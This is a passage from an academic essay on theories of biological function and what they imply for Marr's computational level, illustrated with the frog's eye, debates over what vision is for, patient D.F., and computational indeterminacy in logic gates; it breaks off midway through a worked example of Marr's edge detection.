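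Bigelow and Pargetter argue partly from a larger version of the duplicate example. If a world exactly like ours had come into existence by chance five minutes ago, the selected-effect account implies that no heart, eye or wing in it would be for anything, which they find hard to believe. They also want purposes to explain survival. Suppose a mutation gives an animal slightly better night vision. On their account, the change has the function of improving night vision from the start, and it may spread because it has that function. On the selected-effect account, it gets the function only after it has spread. A defender of that account can reply that the mutation's effect on night vision is enough to explain why it spread, even if the effect counts as a function only later.

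The heart's noise is a harder case for Bigelow and Pargetter. Doctors diagnose illnesses by listening to the heart, so the sound now helps people survive, and their definition implies that alerting doctors is one of its functions. They agree that this seems wrong, but suggest that the problem is that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping, rather than that their theory leaves out history. Perhaps, they say, a more careful version would exclude contributions that come automatically. They don't write that version, and they treat the case as inconclusive.

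This definition also has trouble with failure. It lets a healthy heart keep its function when the kidneys have failed and the heart's work no longer keeps the patient alive, because the heart would help if the other organs were healthy. But a heart that cannot pump wouldn't raise anybody's chances of survival even then, so the definition gives it no function. Boorse and William Wimsatt had earlier judged an organ by what organs of its kind usually contribute, which makes one bad heart among many good ones a failure. Their approach also implies that a defect would stop being a defect if everybody had it.

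Even a full description of the circuit is not enough here without a description of the animal's body and natural habitat. The word "natural" may also bring some history back into the account. Bigelow and Pargetter say that after a sudden change in the environment, we would at first keep calling the old surroundings the creature's natural habitat, and only gradually apply the term to the new ones.

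### Purposes that depend on an interpreter

Daniel Dennett approached the question through the strategies people use to predict how things behave. Somebody who takes the "design stance" toward an alarm clock set for seven predicts that it will ring at seven because that is how such clocks are supposed to work, without needing to know whether it contains springs or a battery. Somebody who takes the "intentional stance" toward a chess program assumes that it wants to win and has sensible beliefs about the board, and so predicts that it will make a good move. When a thing breaks, we use physics to predict what it will do instead.

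Dennett's 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* describes a vending machine that is built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where it works just as well with the quarter-balboa, a coin it cannot distinguish from a quarter. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but what counts as a mistake has. Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been an error in the United States, but it is what the machine should do in Panama once its new owners have chosen it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. Dennett thinks there may be no answer to what the machine was really for during the move, before anybody had settled on a use for it.

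He takes the same view of organisms, with natural selection in place of the owners. A biologist works out what a part is for by asking what it would be a good design for, given the animal's way of life. The attribution is true if it belongs to the interpretation that makes the most sense of the animal and predicts it best. If two interpretations do equally well, no deeper fact decides between them. The heart counts as a pump because its valves and chambers would make no sense in a noise-maker. Assuming that the duplicate wants lunch would predict its behavior as well as the same assumption predicts yours.

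Valerie Hardcastle and Carl Craver give investigators a larger role in determining what something is for. Hardcastle argued in 1999 that a trait's function depends on the explanatory aims of the science studying it. Craver argued in 2013 that describing a part functionally means placing it in a mechanism for some phenomenon, and that human interests and perspectives help determine which phenomenon that is. For example, a cardiologist studying circulation places the heart's pumping in one mechanism, while a researcher studying how a mother's heartbeat affects her newborn might place the heart's sound in another.

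On this view, a circuit can malfunction, but only relative to a standard that the people studying it apply. So even a complete description of the circuit and its evolutionary history would not be enough to establish whether it is malfunctioning.

Bigelow and Pargetter object to views of this kind, among which they include Cummins's. They point out that we take an interest in rainbows, but nobody thinks mists are for making them, and that hearts would have been for pumping even if no scientist had ever existed. A partial reply is that investigators choose the phenomenon but not which parts contribute to it, so the view does not make functions a matter of whim. But this doesn't explain how hearts could be for pumping without scientists, and that problem matters for the computational level. If the task comes from the theorist's interests, a computational theory can still show that a function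 suits the task. It cannot show that the theorist has found out what the circuit is for, because there was nothing of that kind to find.

| Account | What fixes the purpose or function | Can a heart that cannot pump still be for pumping? | Is a complete description of today's circuit enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | What its predecessors did that led to their being copied or kept | Yes | No, its history is also needed |
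| Causal roles | What it contributes to a chosen capacity of a larger system | No | Only with the larger system described and the capacity chosen |
| Present contribution to survival | How it raises its owner's chances in the natural habitat | No, on Bigelow and Pargetter's definition | No, the body and habitat are also needed |
| Dennett's stances | The reading that best predicts and makes sense of the whole | Yes, if that reading still treats it as a pump | No, its use and surroundings also matter |
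| Investigators' interests | The phenomenon that investigators want to explain | Yes, by a standard they supply | No, their interests are also needed |

### Flies, food or moving specks

Everybody agrees on what a heart is for, and only the reason is in doubt, but it may be unclear what a brain circuit is for even when the physiology is excellent. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, which described several types of fiber running from the frog's retina. One type responds best to a small dark object that moves into view and then moves about intermittently. These fibers did not respond when the experimenters waved a large color photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. They responded very well when the experimenters used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, but the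 response vanished when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together.

"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" asks whether anyone could better describe "a system for detecting an accessible bug." It also reports that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, and will leap at almost any small thing that does. The three descriptions in Egan's frog example therefore give three candidates for what the cells are for: detecting flies, detecting food, or detecting small dark moving specks. If an experimenter dangles a lead pellet and the frog swallows it, the cells' response was an error if they are for detecting food, but correct if they are for detecting moving specks.

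The selected-effect account makes some progress here. In 1984, Elliott Sober distinguished what is selected from what it is selected for, using a child's toy, a tube of balls with sieves inside. Only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since color makes no difference to whether a ball falls through. Likewise, a beetle of the same size would have fed ancestral frogs as well as a fly did, so "flies" looks too narrow as a description of what the circuit is for.

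Food and moving specks are harder to separate. The cells responded to their targets because the targets were small, dark and moving, and the frogs benefited because the targets were nutritious. Neander discussed the general problem in 1995 with an example about antelope. A change in an antelope's hemoglobin lets its blood take up more oxygen, which lets the animal graze higher up the mountain, which helps it survive. Selection favored the change for all of these effects, each of which led to the next. She gave priority to the effect most specific to the part, which for the frog's cells means signaling small dark moving things. Millikan emphasizes the condition that explains why the mechanism helped the animal, and signaling a speck helped feed the frog only when the speck was edible.

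More history would not resolve this, because every episode of selection in which a frog caught a moving speck and was nourished by it fits both descriptions. It is true that the cells are for signaling specks as a means to getting food, but this leaves open whether snapping at the lead pellet shows a failure of the cells or only bad luck. History does narrow the candidates to a few. Nobody would say that the cells are for exercising the frog's legs, though they have that effect too.

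The other accounts also leave a choice between descriptions. For Cummins and Craver, the answer depends on what the theorist wants to explain, as it did in Egan's reply to her reader. Bigelow and Pargetter can say that detecting specks raises a frog's chances of survival because specks in its habitat are edible, but this uses both descriptions and doesn't settle which one gives the circuit's function.

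Dennett imagines a variation in which keepers rescue some frogs from extinction and put them in a zoo with no flies. The keepers launch food pellets past the frogs' eyes, and the frogs thrive. At first we might say that the frogs' fly detectors are being fooled, and after many generations that they have excellent pellet detectors, but Dennett doubts that the purpose changes at a precise moment. The selected-effect account is partly consistent with this, since the pellets gradually become part of the explanation of why frogs still have these cells.

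### Natural tasks and by-products

In 2015 the vision scientist Barton Anderson applied these questions to Marr. He calls Marr's top level inherently teleological, meaning that it explains things by what they are for. Human engineers did not build the visual system, so Anderson concludes that anyone who attributes goals to it has to reconstruct how natural selection shaped it. This includes reconstructing the "fitness function," which is how an animal's reproductive success depended on what its visual system did. Without this reconstruction, a theorist cannot distinguish "natural tasks," the abilities that selection shaped, from by-products.

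He complains that researchers can use Bayesian models, the probabilistic kind used in rational analysis, to make a by-product look rational as easily as a natural task. Selection can hardly have shaped the visual system for reading, for example, because writing is only about five thousand years old and most people's ancestors were illiterate until recently. Yet in 1997 Gordon Legge and his colleagues published a model of an ideal reader, nicknamed Mr. Chips, which moves its gaze along a line of text as efficiently as possible.

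The practice is less careless than it may sound, because not all Bayesian theorists claim to describe what the brain evolved to do. Bechtel and Shagrir observe that Bayesian models describe the function a system ought to compute and assume that the real system comes close, whereas Marr wanted the function it actually computes. They discuss Anderson's reading alongside those that treat the computational level as a description of idealized competence. Their own reading, which matches the computed function to the environment, does not require evidence about evolutionary history.

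How much history a theorist needs under Anderson's argument depends on which account of purpose is correct. The argument is strongest if the selected-effect account is right and only evolution counts. On Millikan's broader version, reading has a purpose even though it is a by-product of evolution, because writing systems have been copied for what they do and people learn to use them with mechanisms that are for learning. On Garson's version, connections in a reader's brain may have lasted longer than competing ones because they helped the reader recognize letters. A theorist of reading would then need some history, but of schools and childhoods rather than evolution. If Craver is right, a theorist may simply choose to explain reading, without appealing to history.

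The worry about by-products comes from a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. When builders rest a dome on four rounded arches, tapering triangular spaces, which Gould and Lewontin call spandrels, appear between the arches as a by-product. In St. Mark's in Venice, artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had created the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin thought many biologists made the same kind of mistake when they divided an animal into traits, invented a use for each, and tried another story if the first failed. The human chin, for example, may be no more than the place where two regions of the growing jaw meet.

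Gould and Lewontin accepted that natural selection produces adaptations, but they argued that a trait can also come to fit a use in other ways, so we can't tell from a good fit alone how it arose. The heart's noise, for example, is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but it is a spandrel, a by-product of the heart's pumping.

By-products can also become useful and then come under selection. In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba suggested that feathers first evolved to keep animals warm, and paleontologists have since found fossils of feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. So feathers, Marr's example of a structure that makes sense only in light of aerodynamics, may not have evolved for flight at first. A gull's wing feathers can still be for flying. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function depends on the effects that explain why selection has kept it recently, and flight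 is certainly one of those effects.

Comparing species can provide some evidence about purposes, even when they depend on selection that nobody witnessed. Darwin gave an example in *On the Origin of Species*. A young mammal's skull bones are not yet fused, and the gaps between them help it through the birth canal. People had admired these gaps as an adaptation for birth, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to climb out of a broken egg, have them too. The gaps must therefore have arisen for some other reason, though selection may since have favoured them in mammals because they help with birth.

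The same reasoning can support a claim about purpose. Birds that hide food have to find it again weeks or months later. In 1989 two teams reported that the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, is larger in families of songbirds that store food than in families that don't, after allowing for body size and the size of the rest of the forebrain. Storing seems to have evolved more than once, so the pattern is some evidence that selection enlarged the hippocampus for remembering places. The evidence is not conclusive, and some later comparisons with more species did not find the link.

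Cavefish show how such evidence can mislead. The Mexican tetra has sighted populations in rivers and several blind populations in dark caves that lost their eyes independently. Selection surely keeps eyes in the river fish because there is something to see, but the darkness of the caves may not fully explain the blindness. William Jeffery and his colleagues found that a developmental signal that gives cavefish wider jaws and more taste buds also makes their eyes degenerate. The loss may be partly a by-product of selection for finding food in the dark.

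Comparison works best when a trait has evolved several times in different circumstances. Many human abilities have evolved only once and leave no fossils, and Lewontin argued in 1998 that we may never know how selection acted on human cognition. Studying frogs with different diets might show that selection shaped the frog's cells for catching prey. But if small moving specks were edible in every habitat where the cells evolved, we could not learn by comparing those frogs whether the cells are for detecting food or specks.

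## How researchers have disagreed about what vision is for

It is even harder to say what vision as a whole is for than what a few cells in a frog's eye are for, because people and animals use vision for so many things. Marr gave an answer for human vision, and researchers have attacked and defended it ever since.

### Marr's goal

Marr began with a claim few people would dispute, that vision turns images of the world into "a description that is useful to the viewer." He admitted that this was vague, since animals use vision for different purposes. Many jumping spiders, for example, use it to tell mates from prey, and one kind treats anything with a red V on its back as a mate.

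Human vision seemed much more general, and Marr got his idea of its goal from a lecture that the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington gave at MIT in October 1973. She described patients with damage to the parietal lobes, toward the back of the brain. Those with damage on the right could recognize a bucket from the side and explain its use, but when they saw it from above they vehemently denied it could be a bucket. Those with damage on the left had often lost their language and could neither name the bucket nor explain its use, but they could still convey that they saw its shape correctly, even from odd angles.

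Most computer vision researchers at the time thought that recognizing objects required every possible kind of knowledge, such as the fact that a black blob on a desk is probably a telephone. Warrington's patients persuaded Marr that vision alone could determine an object's shape. He concluded that the main job of human vision is to build a description of the shapes and positions of things, and that color, texture and motion are secondary. In his theory, the brain first records edges and blobs in the image, then the distance and slant of each visible surface relative to the viewer, and finally the three-dimensional shape of each object in a form that does not depend on the viewpoint. This description is not tied to a particular use, so it could serve for any task.

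Warrington's patients are good evidence that people can see an object's shape without recognizing the object. Marr went further and called recovering shape the main job of vision. That claim ranks shape above everything else vision provides, and Warrington's findings gave no basis for the ranking.

### Gibson's alternative

James Gibson thought that vision exists to guide action. He held that animals mainly perceive "affordances," the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer. Wilson, in *Using task dynamics to quantify the affordances of throwing*, gives the example of asking "can the object be grasped by me?" rather than how large the object is. The answer depends on the animal as well as the object. In 1984 the psychologist William Warren asked short and tall men to judge from pictures which stairs they could climb without using their hands. The tall men accepted higher steps,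 but both groups set the limit at about 0.88 of their own leg length, which matched the limit calculated from a mechanical model of the body.

Gibson's wartime research on landing aircraft suggested how vision might guide movement without a full description of the scene. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, gives the geometry. When someone moves in a straight line at speed V, each point in the scene drifts across their view at an angular speed of

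V sin β / d,

where d is the distance to the point and β is the angle between the point and the direction of travel. Straight ahead, β is zero, so that point stays still while everything around it streams outward. To steer through a gap between two trees, a person or a hawk only has to keep the still point inside the gap. They do not need to know how far away the trees are.

Marr thought Gibson had come closer than anyone else to a computational theory of perception, because Gibson had asked how we get constant perceptions from constantly changing sensations. But he thought Gibson had badly underestimated how hard this is. Gibson wrote that the light reaching a moving observer specifies whether an object is rigid, and that the nervous system in some way resonates to such information. "Yes, to be sure, but how?" Marr replied. He saw picking out the constant features of a scene as an information-processing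 problem that needed a theory.

This is a criticism of Gibson's account of how vision works, and Edelman accepts it while agreeing with Gibson about the goal. He thinks the brain has to compute affordances, and he doubts that a faithful three-dimensional replica of a scene would be much use, because the brain would still have to interpret it. The replica would not, for example, pick out "something to swat a fly with." In his view, what it means to see "depends on what you are and what you do for ..."

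The best argument on Marr's side is that people use vision for an enormous variety of tasks, including new ones. Tarr and Black (1994), in *A computational and evolutionary perspective on the role of representation*, used this argument to defend reconstruction against critics who wanted computer vision systems built around particular tasks. They accepted that such systems are sometimes appropriate, but argued that a collection of them could not match the flexibility of human vision. Gibson sometimes suggested that vision needs no internal representations at all, which is harder to defend. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* points out that animals retrieve objects that are out of sight, so they must use some kind of representation, though it need not be a three-dimensional model.

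All these arguments give reasons why a general description of shape would or would not be useful, but only experiments can establish whether people have one.

### Warren's case that Marr solved the wrong problem

Warren made the experimental case in *Does This Computational Theory Solve the Right Problem?* (2012). He argued that Marr had taken the goal of vision to be a Euclidean description of the world, one that gets lengths and angles right. An image does not contain enough information for this, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. Marr therefore had to add assumptions about the world, and in Warren's view many of them were not true often enough for the resulting methods to be reliable. Warren also argued that people do not recover Euclidean shape but reliably perceive qualitative shape, such as where a surface has hills, valleys and ridges.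 He thought that the pattern of changes across an image specifies this qualitative shape without extra assumptions.

A portrait on a coin illustrates the difference. The relief is very shallow, so almost every length and angle in depth is wrong for a human head. But the nose still stands out from the cheeks and the eyes are set back under the brow, so we easily see a face.

Much of the evidence about lengths comes from James Todd, Farley Norman and their colleagues. *The Visual Perception of Three-Dimensional Length* (Norman, Todd and colleagues, 1996) reports four experiments in which people compared or adjusted lengths, using both computer displays and real objects in a natural setting. People were very good at this when the lines were at right angles to the line of sight. When the lines pointed in random directions in space, the smallest difference people could detect was about ten times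 as large. Perceived length also changed systematically with viewing distance. In other experiments, people who had to make an object as deep as it was wide, or set two planes at a right angle, made large errors and disagreed widely with one another.

It does not follow that vision has some other goal. Some of the errors look like those of a system that calculates Euclidean shape from a bad estimate of distance. Suppose a ball at distance D takes up an angle θ of the view and produces a disparity δ between its nearest and farthest visible points, and that the eyes are a distance I apart. Then, approximately,

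width = θD, and depth = δD²/I.

Calculated depth depends on the square of the viewing distance D, so a wrong value of D distorts the ball's shape as well as its size. If the brain always assumed a distance of one meter, a ball half a meter away would look twice as deep as it should relative to its width, and one two meters away would look half as deep. In 1991 Elizabeth Johnston reported errors in these directions. Cylinders viewed in stereo looked stretched in depth at about half a meter and flattened at about two meters. She attributed this to a mistaken estimate of the viewing distance, which would mean that the brain does the right calculation with a wrong input.

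Experiments with motion are harder to explain this way. In 1979 Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points are enough to determine the shape of a rigid object, if the points do not all lie in one plane. Two views leave open how far the object is stretched in depth. In 1990 Todd and Paola Bressan tested people with moving patterns made from two or more views. With only two, people were good at judging whether lines lay in a single plane, which stretching does not change, and much worse at comparing lengths and angles. More views hardly helped, although they contained the missing information. Even a poor system for recovering exact shape ought to benefit from a third view. This is the strongest reason to think that Warren is right about the goal of vision and that people are not just bad at achieving the goal Marr proposed.

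Even so, the division between exact and qualitative shape may be too simple. Noest, van Ee and van den Berg (2006) agree that people are strikingly insensitive to overall depth, but say that people accurately discriminate how surfaces curve. This should be impossible if vision ignored every property that stretching changes. Other experiments have found people rather poor at judging how strongly a surface curves, though they could usually detect a change of 4 to 10 degrees in its slant. Todd and Petrov (2022), in *The many facets of shape*, treat shape as a collection of attributes whose importance depends on the context. If so, "recovering shape" is not a single goal that vision either has or lacks.

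Most of these experiments asked people to make judgments. If vision for action is separate from the vision people use to make judgments, such tests may miss what the action system can do. In 1992 Jack Loomis and his colleagues had people look at a target on the ground up to 12 meters away, close their eyes and walk to it. On average they stopped in about the right place. They could not correct themselves on the way, so their brains must have registered the distance fairly well. Yet the same researchers found large errors when people outdoors had to match a distance in depth to a distance from side to side. Tyler, in *Shape Processing as Inherently Three-Dimensional*, argues that planning actions requires a representation of three-dimensional layout, so recovering three-dimensional shape is a primary goal of vision after all.

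### Two pathways and patient D.F.

The idea that vision has separate divisions was familiar by then. In 1983 Mortimer Mishkin, Leslie Ungerleider and Kathleen Macko described two routes leading forward from the visual cortex. Monkeys with damage to the lower, or ventral, route into the temporal lobe had trouble telling objects apart. Monkeys with damage to the upper, or dorsal, route into the parietal lobe could still tell objects apart but had trouble choosing which of two covered food wells was closer to a landmark. The researchers concluded that the ventral route deals with what an object is and the dorsal route with where it is.

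David Milner and Melvyn Goodale proposed a different division in the early 1990s, largely because of a patient known as D.F., whose brain was damaged by carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. She could still see colors and fine textures, but she could not recognize objects by their shape or tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. In 1991, Goodale, Milner and their colleagues tested her with a slot they could turn to different angles. When they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, without reaching toward it, her answers were close to random. But she could post the card through the slot almost as well as healthy people, and she began turning it to the right angle as soon as her hand started to move.

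Some patients with parietal damage have roughly the opposite problem. They can describe how a slot is tilted, but they misdirect their hand or turn it the wrong way when they reach for it. Milner and Goodale concluded that the ventral route supports conscious perception of objects and the dorsal route controls actions directed at them. Goodale and Humphrey wrote in *The objects of action and perception* that separate but interacting systems evolved for the two jobs. In *Two visual systems and two theories of perception*, Joel Norman (2002) used the division to reconcile the older rival theories. He proposed that theories on which the brain constructs a description of the world mostly concern the ventral system, while Gibson's mostly concerns the dorsal one.

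If perception and action rely on separate visual systems, "What is vision for?" would have no single answer, but that does not mean the action system produces Marr's general-purpose description. When experimenters asked D.F. to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded only about half the time, and she was often off by a quarter turn. Her surviving action system seems to have supplied the direction of a line but not the whole shape.

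Later researchers have questioned how clean the separation is. In 2012 Marc Himmelbach and his colleagues compared D.F.'s published results with those of a larger group of healthy people and concluded that her actions were less normal than they had seemed. The same year, Thomas Schenk reported that her grip stopped matching the width of objects when mirrors made them appear where there was nothing to touch. He suggested that she had been relying on touch to make up for her poor vision. Goodale's group replied that reaching for nothing is a kind of pretending, which may depend on the ventral route. They found that her grip still matched the width she saw when there was always an object to touch, even though that object was the same width every time. It is therefore unlikely that she used touch alone to judge how wide to open her hand, though her actions may still be worse than a healthy person's.

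*Optic Flow*, which reviews Gibson's legacy, objects more fundamentally that the two-pathway account is "somewhat misleading" and that it is premature to assign functions to separate parts of the brain before we know more about what the brain is doing as a whole. D.F.'s case is good evidence that one ability can survive the loss of another. But like the cases of Warrington's patients, it is evidence about abilities, and we identify the surviving system's job as guiding the hand partly because we already know what people use their hands for.

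### Perception tuned to fitness

Marr, Gibson, and Milner and Goodale all assumed that vision mostly informs animals about real features of the world. Donald Hoffman and Manish Singh reject this assumption in *Computational Evolutionary Perception*, written for a journal issue in Marr's honor, and object to his claim that human vision usually "delivers a true description of what is there." They argue that natural selection favors whatever helps an organism reproduce, and that what helps depends on the organism, its condition and what it is doing as well as on the state of the world.

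Their evidence is a set of evolutionary games in which simulated organisms with different kinds of perception compete for resources. A small example shows how the result can arise. Suppose patches of ground contain 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of salt, all equally common. Patches with 2 or 3 units are worth 10 points to an animal, while those with 1 (too little) or 4 (too much) are worth nothing. The animal can see only two colors. If one color means 1 or 2 units and the other means 3 or 4, patches of either color are worth 5 points on average, so seeing the color doesn't help. If one color means 2 or 3 units and the other means 1 or 4, the animal can pick out the good patches, and it will average 7.5 points instead of 5 when it chooses between two random patches. It will therefore outcompete an animal that sees the first pair of colors, even though its own colors don't tell it which patch has more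 salt.

The main objection is that this works because the animal has only one need. If it sometimes wants as much salt as possible, the colors become useless, because the patches of each color contain 2.5 units on average. An animal with both needs would do best to see all four levels, and it would then be seeing how much salt there is. Marlene Berke and her colleagues made this argument in 2022 with evolutionary simulations, in which accurate perception tended to win when the organisms' goals varied but their perceptual systems could not change to suit each one. Marr similarly said that the benefit of objective vision is flexibility. Which side is right about people therefore depends on how varied the demands on our ancestors' vision were, and we cannot learn that from a simulation.

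Selection favors traits only for their effect on fitness, but vision might have increased fitness by showing animals where things are, just as hearts increased it by pumping blood. Showing animals where things are could therefore still be the purpose of vision, so Hoffman and Singh's case depends on the games.

### Wrong goal or imperfect system

When a system does badly at its supposed goal, we can conclude that it has a different goal or that it achieves this one imperfectly. People often forget names, but we don't infer that memory must be for something else.

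Marr judged two apparent visual errors differently in the same chapter. A housefly chases other flies, but it will also chase a falling leaf, or an elephant a hundred yards away, if the target takes up the right amount of its view. Marr did not consider this a poor attempt at judging size. Reichardt and Poggio had found equations for the fly's steering that depend on the target's direction and how fast that direction is changing, with no term for its real size or distance. Flies also have enough energy for a few wasted chases. But when a straight stick looks bent in water, Marr thought that human vision was failing at its normal job. The same processing usually gets sticks right in air, and evolution has not equipped it to allow for refraction. He suggested that herons, which spot fish from above the surface, might make the correction.

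Warren describes an African fish that is more like the case of the stick. It senses objects by the distortions they cause in an electric field around its body, and it judges distance by how blurred the edge of the distortion is relative to its strength. This works for most objects, but a metal sphere 3 centimeters away produces the same ratio as a cube 4.5 centimeters away. When experimenters trained fish to swim to the nearer of two objects, the fish misjudged spheres by the predicted 1.5 centimeters. Nobody concludes that the fish's sense is for something other than distance, since it works well on the objects the fish normally meets, which rarely include metal spheres.

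Human errors about three-dimensional shape fall between these cases. They occur in ordinary surroundings as well as strange ones, and in Todd and Bressan's experiment people failed to use information that would have corrected them. Both facts favor the view that exact shape was never the goal. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* reports that the field is at a crossroads, with some researchers abandoning the idea of an exact internal map. But Warren also wanted to restate the goals of vision in terms of what people perceive well. Like rational analysis, this risks adjusting the task until nobody can fail at it.

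A carpenter's ruler measures length more exactly than eyes can. Whether it makes up for a defect in vision, as glasses do, depends on whether judging exact length was ever part of vision's job. Measuring people's errors more precisely would not settle this question. It is more relevant that the errors seem to do so little harm. The dashes painted on a road can look three or four times as long up close as they did from several meters away, and drivers don't notice or need to. A 20 percent error matters more to someone about to jump a stream, but on Gibson's view even they only need to see whether they can clear it, which is possible without knowing its width.

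## What circuits and algorithms can settle about purpose

More exact measurements of what people see would not settle what vision is for, but looking inside the brain might. Suppose neuroscientists knew every connection in a circuit and every step of the algorithm it carries out. They might use this knowledge to rule out some goals, or to establish which function the circuit computes, what the circuit is for, or what counts as a mistake. These are four different achievements, and they are easy to confuse.

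### Ruling out a goal

In very dim light, people see only with their rods, one of the two main kinds of light-sensitive cell in the eye, and cannot see colors. A rod's response depends on how many photons it absorbs, whatever their wavelength. Suppose rods absorb half of the green photons that reach them but only a tenth of the orange ones. Then 100 green photons and 500 orange photons both lead to 50 absorptions, so a rod responds identically to a faint green light and a brighter orange one. No later stage of the brain can use this response to tell the two lights apart.

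Information theory gives the general rule. If a circuit's output Y depends on some feature X of the world only through the signal S that the circuit receives, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; S),

where I(X; S) measures how much one can learn about X from S. When the right-hand side is zero, the output is no better than a guess. A circuit that carries no information about X therefore cannot reliably compute X, however good its algorithm is.

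Wiring can rule out some computations even when the input is informative. The network behind the reflex that steadies our eyes has to track where the eyes are pointing, using signals about how fast they are moving. When the eyes are still, their velocity is zero wherever they point, so a circuit whose output depended only on its present input could not do this. The network must somehow store the effects of earlier signals.

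What information a circuit carries can also depend on its surroundings. In a pond where most small moving things are edible, the frog's speck-detecting cells carry information about whether the frog is looking at food. If an experimenter dangles food pellets and lead pellets equally often, the same cells carry no information about which kind the frog is looking at. An anatomist who had only the frog's brain could not tell these situations apart.

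The rule excludes abilities, but a circuit can keep a purpose it can no longer fulfill. If an injury cuts both optic nerves, the visual cortex receives no information from the eyes and cannot compute anything about the scene. On the selected-effect account, the cortex is still for seeing, just as a diseased heart is still for pumping. To rule out a purpose on that account, we would have to show that the circuit's ancestors could not do the job either. On Cummins's causal-role account, it is enough to show that the circuit cannot do the job now.

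Many goals pass the test. The optic nerve carries information about the shapes of objects, the slant of surfaces, the direction we are moving and whether a step is low enough to climb. It carries enough information for every goal that Marr, Gibson and their successors proposed for human vision.

### Which function a circuit computes

An electronic device has two inputs and one output, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. It is the mirror image of the gate in Shagrir's robot example. The table describes the device completely, first in voltages and then under two ways of labeling them.

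| Inputs | Output | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | False, false → false | True, true → true |
| Low, high | Low | False, true → false | True, false → true |
| High, low | Low | True, false → false | False, true → true |
| High, high | High | True, true → true | False, false → false |

The third column describes AND and the fourth describes OR, and nothing inside the device favors either labeling.

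The same problem arises in arithmetic. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out that an adder can also serve as a multiplier. A device that turns signals of size 2 and 3 into a signal of size 5 is adding if each signal's size is the number it represents. But if a signal of size x represents 2ˣ, the same device is multiplying 4 by 8 to get 32. Slide rules, which engineers used before electronic calculators, work this way. The user adds two lengths and reads the product from the markings.

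Relabeling cannot turn a function into just any other function. A device whose output is high when at least two of its three inputs are high computes "majority" whether high means true or false. Swapping true and false also cannot turn OR into XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A device can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees that larger voltages stand for 1. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Shagrir describes a pair of gates, here called A and B, that receive the same two inputs. Their voltages can be low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) or high (over 5 volts).

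| Inputs, in either order | Output of gate A | Output of gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Low and low | Low | Low |
| Low and middle | Middle | Middle |
| Middle and middle | Middle | Middle |
| Low and high | Middle | High |
| Middle and high | Middle | High |
| High and high | High | Middle |

Suppose we count high voltages as 1 and all others as 0. Gate A then computes AND and gate B computes XOR. If we read the two outputs together as a binary number, the device adds its inputs, since 1 and 1 produce 10, which is binary for 2. If we count middle voltages as 1 too, both gates compute OR and the device no longer adds. The function it computes therefore depends on which voltages we count as 1.

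Shagrir thinks that brain circuits may well be like this, because a complicated system has many parts whose activity we can divide up in different ways. He argues that a computational theory describes only the structure that matters for the task in question. Suppose Mary and Paul compute depth from disparity in the same way, but one of Mary's neurons has a third stable state, so her circuit also computes another function. A theorist of vision would ignore the other function and describe both circuits the same way. For the same reason, Shagrir thinks the visex and the audex could need different computational descriptions, even though they are physically identical and Egan considers them computationally identical. In his view, what the signals represent determines which function is relevant. He later called this the "master argument" for the semantic view, on which meaning helps to determine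 what a physical system computes.

If Shagrir is right, it is risky to infer a circuit's task from the function it computes, because identifying the function may already require some knowledge of the task.

In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) replies that the voltages are enough. If we put our device and its mirror image in the same machine, we could easily tell them apart without knowing what any voltage stood for. The full table for Shagrir's device already describes what it computes, and addition is only one use people might make of it. Dewhurst agrees that physical structure cannot settle whether a gate computes AND or OR, but he denies that this is a question about its computation. *Miscomputing Individualistically* also holds that computational structure depends only on physical structure, so a system's environment and its role in a larger system make no difference.

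This makes the computation definite, but it also means that an adder with two voltage ranges and an adder with three would perform different computations, even though both add. Dewhurst admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two physical systems are ever computationally equivalent, and he is unsure how best to respond. One option is to rely on experts to say which physical differences matter. His view also defines "computation" so narrowly that we could know what a circuit computes without knowing whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate, so we would learn very little about what the circuit is for.

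Other philosophers look to the wider system. Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that Shagrir's device carries out several computations, but thinks the device's interaction with its immediate surroundings determines which one matters. Egan also appeals to causes in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She says the robot's arm moves after one touch in one arrangement but needs two in the other because the gate receives different voltages. She argues that once we specify how the gate responds to those voltages, there is nothing left for facts about representation to settle.

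Egan's causal facts explain what the arm does, but not whether it should move at one touch or wait for two. A gripper may close too early because its sensors are connected wrongly, and an accurate description of those connections would then explain the early closing without showing that it is a mistake.

### From the computed function to the purpose

Suppose we agree on which function a circuit computes. Marr's theory of edge detection is a good example of how much we would still have to argue for. In this theory, early vision does three things:

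1. It blurs the image slightly, which removes fine detail and noise.
2. It takes the second derivative of the brightness, which measures how quickly the rate of change is itself changing.
3. It finds the zero-crossings, the places where the second derivative changes sign.

Marr wrote the first two steps as ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image, G is a bell-shaped blurring function and ∇² is the second derivative in two dimensions. He thought this precisely described what many cells in the retina signal.

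A row of eight brightness values shows how it works. After blurring, suppose that the values are

10, 10, 11, 14, 18, 21, 22, 22.

The differences between successive brightness values are 0, 1, 3, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The changes between those differences, which correspond to the second derivative, are 1, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −1. They switch from positive to negative between the fourth and fifth brightness values, 14 and 18, where the brightness rises most steeply.

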